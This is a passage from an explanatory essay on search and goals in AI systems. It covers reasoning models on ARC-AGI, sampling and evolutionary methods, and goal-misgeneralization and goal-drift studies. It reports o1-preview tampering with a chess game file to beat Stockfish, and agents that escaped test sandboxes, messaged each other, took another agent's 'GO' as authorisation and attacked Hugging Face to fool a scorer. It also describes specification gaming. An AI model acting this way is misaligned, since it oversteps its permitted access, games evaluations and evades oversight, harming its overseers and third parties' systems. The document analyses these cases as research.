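The paper also argues that wandering makes success exponentially less likely as problems grow. If a model overlooks the right option one time in ten at each step, it stays on track through 5 steps 59% of the time, through 20 steps 12%, and through 50 steps 0.5%. This assumes the model never returns to an option it overlooked, and good backtracking would improve these odds. Newer models may also explore better than those in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier, but even disorganised exploration is a form of search.

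### The dispute over o3

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model that did far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-1. In this test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning, had scored 5%. On 100 private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. (OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the test's public training puzzles.)

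François Chollet, who created the test, offered an explanation in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In his view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs. It can retrieve one that suits the prompt, but it can't combine several into a new program for an unfamiliar task. He proposed that o3 could do this by searching through possible chains of thought, each of which works as a program in natural language. He compared the process to AlphaZero's tree search and supposed that a second model evaluates the candidates, but he said the details were speculation.

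OpenAI's researchers gave a simpler description. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes one of them, Nat McAleese, who called o3's predecessor o1 "just an LLM trained with RL" and said that o3 scaled up the same kind of training. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI first thought that o1 searched with a separate evaluator, but later took a similar view. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he argued that all the search could take place in training, where reinforcement learning tries answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely.

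The published token counts give some support to Lambert. The larger o3 run used 5.7 billion tokens for 100 puzzles with 1,024 samples each, or about 56,000 tokens per sample. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens with 6 samples each, which also comes to about 56,000. So the larger run apparently made more attempts of the same length, instead of searching more deeply within each attempt. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), Lambert made a similar estimate for the larger run and concluded that one model writing one stream of text could account for it. There could still be a tree search inside each sample, but the token counts can be explained without one.

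OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when a programming problem is hard to check, o3 often writes a second program that is slow but simple, and compares its outputs with those of its first, faster program. If the outputs differ, something is wrong and o3 can revise its answer. OpenAI says that nobody designed this strategy and that it emerged from reinforcement learning.

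Part of the dispute is therefore about what "search" means. If a model proposes programs in its written reasoning, tests them and rejects the failures, it searches, even if it is one model writing one stream of text. Chollet and McAleese could both be right about that much, but not about whether an outer program explored several branches while a second model scored them. ARC Prize, Chollet's organisation, has also used the word in a narrower sense, in a table that lists R1 and o1 at its low setting as "no search".

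OpenAI could settle the factual part by releasing records of how the preview version ran, which would show whether a program kept several unfinished chains of thought and discarded some. If it published that version's weights, outsiders could check whether a single stream reproduces the scores. Testing the released product is less helpful, because ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it uses a different model from the preview. The released model scored 53% at its medium setting, while most systems with a single chain of thought stayed around 30%. ARC Prize suggested that advanced sampling might explain the difference, but called this speculative. It also found that answers which took longer were more often wrong. Harder puzzles probably take longer and also produce more mistakes, so this finding doesn't imply that the extra reasoning was useless.

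### Choosing the best of many answers

In best-of-N sampling, a program samples N answers from a model, scores them and returns the best one. The system as a whole searches, though the model's own text may contain no search. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used this method on ARC-AGI before o3 appeared. ARC Prize reports that he scored 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and testing each one on the example grids. Each doubling of the number of programs raised the score by about the same amount.

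A method like this is limited by how well it chooses among its candidates. OpenAI used one at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. A specially trained version of o1 wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem, but the rules allowed only 50 submissions per problem. A selection program grouped the candidates by their outputs on test inputs the model had made up, then ranked the groups partly by using a learned scoring function.

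| System and method of choice | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Specialised o1, 50 programs chosen at random | 156 |
| Specialised o1, 50 programs chosen by the selection program | 213 |
| Specialised o1, 10,000 submissions per problem | 362 |
| o3, the 50 programs that took the most computation out of 1,024 | 396 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points, so the specialised o1 had written enough good programs to win one, but the selection program couldn't pick them out. The o3 result came from a later test on the same problems. o3 needed no elaborate selection, probably because it had already done much of the checking in its written reasoning.

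In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues reached a gold-medal score on that year's problems with a model whose weights anyone can download, again by generating many programs, grouping them and ranking the groups. The system in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) works in a closed loop, so it can refine its programs over several rounds.

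If no checker is available, a program can take the most common answer, using agreement as the score. Lambert thinks OpenAI combined o3's 1,024 samples this way. If 10% of those samples gave the right answer and 25% gave the same wrong one, the program would choose a wrong answer even though more than a hundred samples were right.

### Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

To compare models over many attempts, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample has probability p of being correct, then

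pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k counts a success whenever at least one of k samples is correct. A model that is right 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of about 18% and a pass@100 of about 87%. The measure doesn't test whether the correct answer can be picked out from the samples.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models trained by reinforcement learning with the base models they started from. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts at each problem, but the base models did better when allowed many. In an invented example of how this can happen, half the problems on a test are easy and half are hard. The base model is right on 30% of its attempts at easy problems and 2% of its attempts at hard ones. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

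| Samples per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely but doesn't add new ones. By contrast, they found that distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model, can give a model new patterns of reasoning.

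This kind of reinforcement learning samples many answers, finds the correct ones and adjusts the weights until the model produces similar answers at the first attempt. If best-of-N sampling from the base model would find the same solutions, the training is a good example of amortisation, because the base model would have to repeat the search for every question.

Lucky guesses also raise pass@k when k is large, which weakens the evidence. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a pass@1000 of 63%. Guessing is much less of a problem when the answer is a computer program that has to pass many tests.

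It is also hard to say what would count as a new solution, because a language model gives almost any text some probability, however tiny. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. The base model would then complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 98%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time. No realistic number of samples from the base model would have found the proof, but one could still say that training only made an existing solution more likely.

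*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training can take a model beyond its base model if it follows a curriculum, an ordered series of problems. Order plausibly matters because a model gets no reward for a hard problem it never solves, and so learns nothing from it. Training on easier problems first can raise its success rate on the steps that hard ones require. Yue and colleagues' result may therefore reflect how developers trained those particular models rather than a general limit on reinforcement learning.

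### Evolving programs

Best-of-N sampling doesn't use earlier attempts to improve later ones. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps its better attempts and builds on them. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly gives a language model some of the best programs so far, prompts it to propose changes, runs the changed programs and stores those that score well.

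In one case, AlphaEvolve looked for a faster way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. The language model only had to propose changes that were sometimes useful, because the evaluator rejected the rest.

Similar methods spread quickly. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the "refinement loop" the defining theme of that year's competition. In a refinement loop, a program improves its solution to each puzzle over repeated rounds. These systems resemble the novelty search that evolved maze-running robots, but a language model can make informed changes, whereas random mutations usually do harm.

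### One attempt or many at Erdős's problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and several hundred are still open. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a test that uses 68 of the most significant ones. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, and a separate program called Comparator checks the proof (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

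Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved anything, and it solved 2 of the 68. Epoch then gave the same model more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the software around it. Over all attempts, it solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
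| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The extra solutions were expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of the official run at roughly $20,000 ($10,000 per solved problem) and of all attempts at over $220,000 (at least $44,000 per solved problem).

Repeated attempts account for only part of the gain from two to five problems. The model solved problem 1 in the official run, but the solution cost $405 and so didn't count. Epoch had underestimated the model's prices, so the failed attempts in that run had actually cost $545 to $572. The successful attempt at problem 571 cost more than the failed official attempt could have, so the larger budget may have made the difference. Problem 548 is the best example of the value of repetition, because a later attempt solved it for less than the failed official attempt had cost,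 though a change in the software might have helped.

Another 56 problems got two to five complete attempts each, 172 in total, and all of them failed. The model probably could not solve most of these problems within those budgets, but it may have failed on a few through bad luck. If a problem has a one-in-three chance of success per attempt, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time. Other methods can also work. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

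Each attempt was itself a long search, in which the model could write arguments, run calculations, and revise its proof for hours. Attempts at the same problem sometimes produced different arguments. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also used three.

### Where the objective sits

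In textbook search, the objective is one of the program's inputs. When a language model takes part in a search, the objective can be in several places, and sometimes in more than one:

| Case | What supplies the objective | What applies it to candidates |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 game, Stream of Search | The prompt | The model's own judgement of its steps |
| Training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | The training reward | Rules that check answers, code and format |
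| o3 on a programming problem | The prompt | The model's judgement, with tests that it writes |
| Majority vote | The prompt | Agreement among samples |
| Greenblatt's best-of-N | The example grids in the puzzle | A program that runs each candidate |
| AlphaEvolve | The user's evaluator | The same evaluator |
| The Erdős problems | A statement in Lean | Comparator, with the model's own judgement along the way |

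When a model judges its own steps, it relies only on what it learned in training about which steps tend to work, and this can differ from what the user asked for. For example, a model playing the 24 game may use the same 8 twice, which breaks the rules, and still write that it has succeeded.

An outside checker would catch that mistake, but checkers can have gaps too. A program can fit all the example grids of an ARC puzzle by coincidence and fail on the new one. The Erdős test uses Comparator to close such gaps. Comparator rejects a proof if it changes the statement, redefines a term the statement depends on, or adds its own assumption, since any of these could make a hard problem trivial.

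## Whether the search space limits what a system pursues

Both sides of the argument about bounded search spaces agree that a chess engine limited to legal moves can't act outside chess, and that a system with a wider range of actions may find other ways to win. Responsible Intelligent Systems argued that bringing up wider systems, such as the chess-playing drone, begs the question, because the argument was about algorithms that people define for one problem. Most AI in 2018 fit that description. Many language models now work as agents that run commands on a computer, so the value of the argument depends on what kind of search space these agents have.

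### Closed and open action spaces

An action space is the set of things a system can do at each step. We can call it closed if its designers can specify every action and its effects, and open if they can't. A chess engine's action space is closed, while that of an agent with a command line is open:

| | Chess engine | Agent with a command line |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the actions? | The rules of chess and a programmer | Nobody in full, since many people wrote the software that the commands can reach |
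| Can anyone list them? | Yes, in every position | Only as strings of characters |
| Does anyone know their effects? | Yes, from the rules | Only for some of them |
| Does the objective apply in states nobody foresaw? | No such states arise, because the rules cover every position | Often, because a test can still return an answer |

A search space is open when nobody can write down what every possible action does, however many actions there are. Chess has a vast number of possibilities, but it isn't open, because the rules determine what every move does. An agent that can type 100 characters, using the 95 on a standard keyboard, has about 10¹⁹⁸ possible commands. A simple program could list them in order, but nobody could write down what they all do, because the effects depend on the machine's files and installed programs, the network it connects to, and flaws that nobody has found yet.

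The last row matters most for the argument, which starts from the premise that an objective has meaning only relative to the space on which people defined it. Suppose a program checks whether Black has won by reading a file that stores the game. The check returns "true" if Black's moves led to checkmate, but also if somebody edited the file to show checkmate. The objective therefore has a definite value even in a state its author never considered, though perhaps not the value the author would have wanted.

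### Reasoning models against a chess engine

In early 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested how language models try to win at chess when they have an open action space. It told seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, reports that the models played Black, entered their moves through a command shell and had a scratchpad for written reasoning. The models therefore had an open action space, while Stockfish had a closed one.

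Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model, according to TIME. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its trials. While losing one game, it wrote that the task was to win against the engine, Stockfish, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position, and Stockfish resigned. The slightly older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to interfere only when the researchers prompted them to. The newer reasoning models o1 and o3-mini never tried.

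These rates are approximate. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told TIME that developers often change their models without telling users, so a later test might give different results. The researchers left out early o1-preview trials because the model interfered more often in them than it did later. R1's figures may be too low, since its service was unstable during the study and the model had less time to think.

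One critic also objected to the prompt, arguing that the study had read bad behaviour into an ambiguous instruction. Changing a game file is not wrong in itself, the critic said, and a programmer who wanted to see how Stockfish handles lost positions might do it without hesitation. Another commenter replied that ambiguous tasks are the whole subject of such research, because nobody can fully specify what they want from an AI system.

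The criticism is important for judging whether o1-preview misbehaved, but it does little to help the bounded-space argument. A model with a chess objective pursued it by means outside chess, which Responsible Intelligent Systems had called "impossible by definition" for a chess program. Whether a system can leave its search space depends on how the space is defined. If the space is everything the system is able to do, the claim that it cannot leave is trivially true, and a defender could say the researchers widened the space when they supplied a shell. If the space is what the designers had in mind, the claim is false for agents like o1-preview, though it remains true of Stockfish, which played only legal moves throughout.

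### The attack on Hugging Face

In the chess study, the researchers gave the models a shell, but in July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached systems that nobody had meant them to reach. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it got in. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no access to the internet or to other agents. The agents could install software from an internal service, however, and they found ways to use that service to exchange messages and get onto the internet.

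Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

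Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board.

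Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking in. They kept going because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hundreds of them eventually turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find records of other test runs. METR concludes that the attack seemed primarily aimed at understanding how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that agents also gave this reason most often in their written reasoning.

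OpenAI puts more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls "a primary driver" of the incident. The two accounts may partly describe different stages, since METR looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. METR also warns that its account of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable, because it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

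The agents tried to fool a scorer that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the one they already had. They acted on a mistaken belief about the test, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

This incident is a harder case for the bounded-space argument than the drone, because nobody chose to put Hugging Face's servers in these agents' search space. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it had no important gaps. The space was larger than anyone knew because it included undiscovered flaws in the surrounding software.

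### Whose objective the agents pursued

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took the incident to show how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people assign them. This is roughly right, but the agents pursued a passing score, the part of the assignment that still seemed achievable, rather than the objective as written. When a task is impossible, an agent can't do what the instructions ask, but it may still be able to look as though it has. The instructions here told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks.

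Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to collect information about the scorer for other agents. They ended their runs early or risked breaking their own tasks. Many believed they had little to lose because they had already seen the flag and thought the scorer would disqualify them for it. But METR also describes a general inclination to help "peers", which nobody had asked for in these tasks.

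OpenAI attributes part of this to agents adopting goals from one another. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. An objective sent by another agent still comes from outside the system, so it counts as assigned, even though no person assigned it.

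The incident is therefore weak evidence of an independent goal. The agents started with tasks from OpenAI, and they mostly sought credentials, access and information because these seemed useful for passing. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that almost any objective would favour subgoals like these, and here an assigned objective was enough to produce them. A tendency to seek passing scores on every task, or to help other agents in every setting, would be closer to a goal of the model's own. But a week of runs on one set of tasks can't show whether a tendency lasts or carries over to other contexts.

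### Why systems game their instructions

Researchers call this kind of behaviour specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on an evaluation. By this definition, the attack on Hugging Face was only an attempt at specification gaming, because it did not raise the agents' scores. The definition does not specify why a system would act this way, and there are at least four explanations.

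One explanation is that the models misread their instructions. This is plausible for the chess study, because an instruction to win doesn't specify how. It doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack well, because the agents discussed the restriction at length and went to great trouble to get around it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested clearer instructions in eight settings by telling models not to use the specific exploit available. In one setting, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale, and the instruction reduced gaming to nearly zero. In programming tasks where one of the tests required a wrong answer, the instruction helped much less. So misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

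Training may also have rewarded similar shortcuts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, and the rate of gaming rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, which makes sense if training included many programming problems. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code during the run, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

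However, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the increase comes from rewarded shortcuts and how much from the general style of reasoning that training teaches. Some of the models were also too weak to carry out the exploits before this training. The chess study isn't evidence that training models to reason always makes them cheat, because o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models too. Palisade's researchers thought OpenAI might have tightened its guardrails.

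Imitation could also play a part. Language models learn from text that includes many hackers and cheats, and ExploitGym puts them in the role of a hacker. On janus's simulator view, an agent might stay in character. The agents also copied one another, for example by adopting another agent's mailbox system for messages. Imitating human text doesn't explain why reinforcement learning raises the rate of gaming, since both models in a pair started from the same text. But models could get the idea of cheating from that text, and training could then strengthen it.

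The fourth explanation is instrumental reasoning, in which the agent works out what would help it reach its objective. One agent in the July incident considered a trick to bypass the scoring process. It estimated in writing that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and carried perhaps a 20% risk of failing the task, so it dropped it. If the text guided the decision, this was a small search over two options.

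If gaming came from reasoning of this kind, more reasoning should produce more of it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested at both high and low reasoning effort gamed more at high effort. The evidence is not strong, because the margins of error overlapped for three of the six, and every model had at least one setting in which extra reasoning reduced gaming.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, training might give a model the habit of looking for the scorer, and the model might then use reasoning to find it in a new environment. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to have serious incidents investigated to find the "motives" behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives.

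### What restricting the space secures

Explaining an agent's behavior is less urgent when a restriction on it works. If an agent can't reach the internet, it won't attack a website, whether it would have done so from habit, imitation or calculation. The bounded-space argument is right about this, which is a good reason to build better sandboxes. After the incident, OpenAI strengthened the isolation between its agents and the internet, among other measures.

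An instruction makes some actions less likely but doesn't remove them from the action space. After the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. But the July experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. If one agent in 20 had compromised something before, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 2,000, or ten in a batch of 20,000. A single agent can be enough to start an incident, since one agent's discovery on the message board reached hundreds of others within hours.

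Even a fully closed space doesn't ensure that a system pursues what people intended. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, a model could only answer a multiple-choice question, and the prompt revealed that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer. This setting had one of the highest average rates of gaming in the study. In another, an email assistant could only mark messages READ or IGNORE, but it could still hide a colleague's suggestion that the user switch to a better assistant. OpenAI describes an older example from a boat-racing game, in which a program using only the game's controls learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

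Agents escaped OpenAI's sandboxes through the package service, which the sandboxes could access because agents sometimes need to install software. Removing every such connection would make agents safer but less useful.

A system's good behaviour in a closed search space is poor evidence of what it would do in an open one. If o1-preview had been able to reply only with legal chess moves, it could not have interfered with the game and would have lost to Stockfish every time. The researchers would not have learned what it does with shell access.

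## Whether a system's objective is its own and lasts

The attack on Hugging Face involved only one set of tasks, so it couldn't show whether the agents had an independent goal. Four tests would help to show it, and an observer could run them all from outside:

1. **Adaptation.** Does the system change its methods when circumstances change, and still bring about the outcome?
2. **Breadth.** Does it pursue the same outcome in unrelated tasks?
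3. **Initiative.** Does it pursue the outcome when nobody has asked for it?
4. **Persistence.** Does it keep pursuing the outcome when its instructions point elsewhere?

| | Satnav | Agent prompted to find a cheap flight | Woman who wants to stay close to her sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Yes, it recalculates after a missed turn | Yes, it tries another site if one is down | Yes, she phones when the trains are on strike |
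| Breadth | No, it only plans routes | No, it ignores flights when it tidies a spreadsheet | Yes, it affects which jobs she takes |
| Initiative | No, it waits for an address | No, it waits for a prompt | Yes, nobody has to remind her |
| Persistence | No, a new address replaces the old one | No, a new prompt replaces the old one | Yes, she refuses when her manager tells her to move abroad |

The middle column describes an agent that works as its developers intend. A real agent might also have goals that aren't in its prompt, and the other three tests are meant to find them. Adaptation alone is enough only for a behavioural goal.

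A system may pursue the same outcome across many tasks only because that outcome helps with almost any task. An agent that collects passwords in every job, for example, may collect them only to complete the job. A tester should therefore look for an outcome that the system pursues even though it doesn't help with the tasks. Some systems can't be given all the tests. For example, the Sokoban network, whose learned value differed slightly from its reward, has only one task and receives no instructions.

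### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on learned goals. The researchers trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the network still steered the character skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

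They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the network keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues a different outcome from the one its training rewarded. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

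A character running right will hit some coins by accident, so the raw scores need a baseline for comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The first agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested a version of the maze with doors and red objects that Hubinger and colleagues had imagined. They trained a network to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the network earned points by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the network went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, though half were useless. This is a small,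 real example of a possibility Wentworth's essay raises, that a network might learn to gather a useful resource as a habit.

These networks had behavioural goals that nobody intended, but the experiments don't show whether the networks searched. A rule such as "move right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce the same behaviour in CoinRun without comparing options. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

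One of their tests does count against a particular kind of search. Training used a second component, called a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, where the coin had always been. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall, it ran straight through all 114 times. If the network had chosen moves by searching for the positions its critic rated highest, the character should have stopped at the wall.

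### Measuring goals by prediction

If an agent ignores the coin, an observer needs a way to tell whether it is pursuing something else or just failing. Dennett proposed asking whether assuming a goal helps predict what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. We start by predicting how a mouse that wanted the cheese would behave. Real mice make mistakes, so the prediction allows for different levels of skill:

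p_β(d | s) = exp(β·U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′, s)), summed over all options d′

Here s is the situation, d is a choice, and U is the utility of the result, which is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The number β sets how reliably the imaginary mouse picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always goes to the cheese. The formula describes the mouse whose behaviour is most random ("maximum entropy") among all those that reach the cheese equally often, so it adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill.

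For a single decision with n options, the measure is

MEG = max E[log p_β(d | s) − log(1/n)], over all values of β

E is the average over what the real mouse does. The first term measures how well the goal predicts the mouse's choices, and the second measures how well a random guess predicts them. For a series of decisions, the differences between the two terms are added together.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is 0.69, because the imaginary mouse then also gets the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess gives ln ½, or about −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum here, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and the mouse's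 behaviour is just as easy to predict from the cheese.

The calculation uses only the mouse's behaviour, so a system can score high without searching internally. A mouse that imagines both directions and compares them gets the same score as one that just turns towards the stronger smell. A system can also search and score zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any outcome the system can't affect, so however many routes a route planner compares, it scores zero for reaching the destination if the driver ignores it.

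The score also depends on the outcome the observer chooses to measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own actions, just as a calculator maximises an objective made up to fit its answer. And MEG covers only the situations observed, so in its training levels the CoinRun network would score as high for reaching the coin as for reaching the end of the level.

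Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to as many as four, the best policy's goal-directedness score fell, because more policies would do well by accident.

### Whether language models use all their ability

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, whose objection to defining optimizers by search came up earlier, worked on a measure that separates the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's result with the best it could have achieved with full use of its abilities:

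goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best possible result − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy, so an accurate estimate requires several. The researchers first test how well the model estimates height when that is its only task, then simulate the towers it would build with that skill. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm and the model's real ones 17 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

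All eight models tested, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across four kinds of task, which suggests a fairly stable tendency. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability. The study covers only goals given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. The models date from early 2025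 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

### Distraction and drift

Something else in the surroundings can also draw a system away from its assigned goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes where it had to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change its performance. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time.

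The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes, one of them with a key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. It may have learned this association from text, whereas the network that hoarded keys learned to do so from rewards in its game.

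A wrong move can also come from a wrong belief. The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were good moves in the reconstructed one, so many errors may reflect a poor map rather than a different goal. The evidence is limited, because changing the activations at a single layer, in the places they tried, didn't change what the model did.

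Longer tasks give an agent more time to drift from its assigned goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal, exposed them to competing ones, and followed them for more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted to some degree. More recent models did better in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), where they were told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits and held to that goal under pressure. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift.

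An agent that resists every distraction from its instructions is persistent in a sense, but the goal it keeps is one it was assigned, and it may have no goal of its own.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a stable wrong goal in models' mistakes. A darts player whose throws all land to the left of the bullseye might be aiming at something else, but one whose throws land all over the board probably isn't. The researchers had each model repeat tasks and measured what share of its error was this kind of scatter. The share grew as models reasoned and acted for longer. The effect of model size varied between experiments.

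The longer a model works, the less its failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The CoinRun network, by contrast, repeatedly went to the same wrong place. An average over many tasks could also hide a goal that affects only a few of them.

### Whether preferences are consistent

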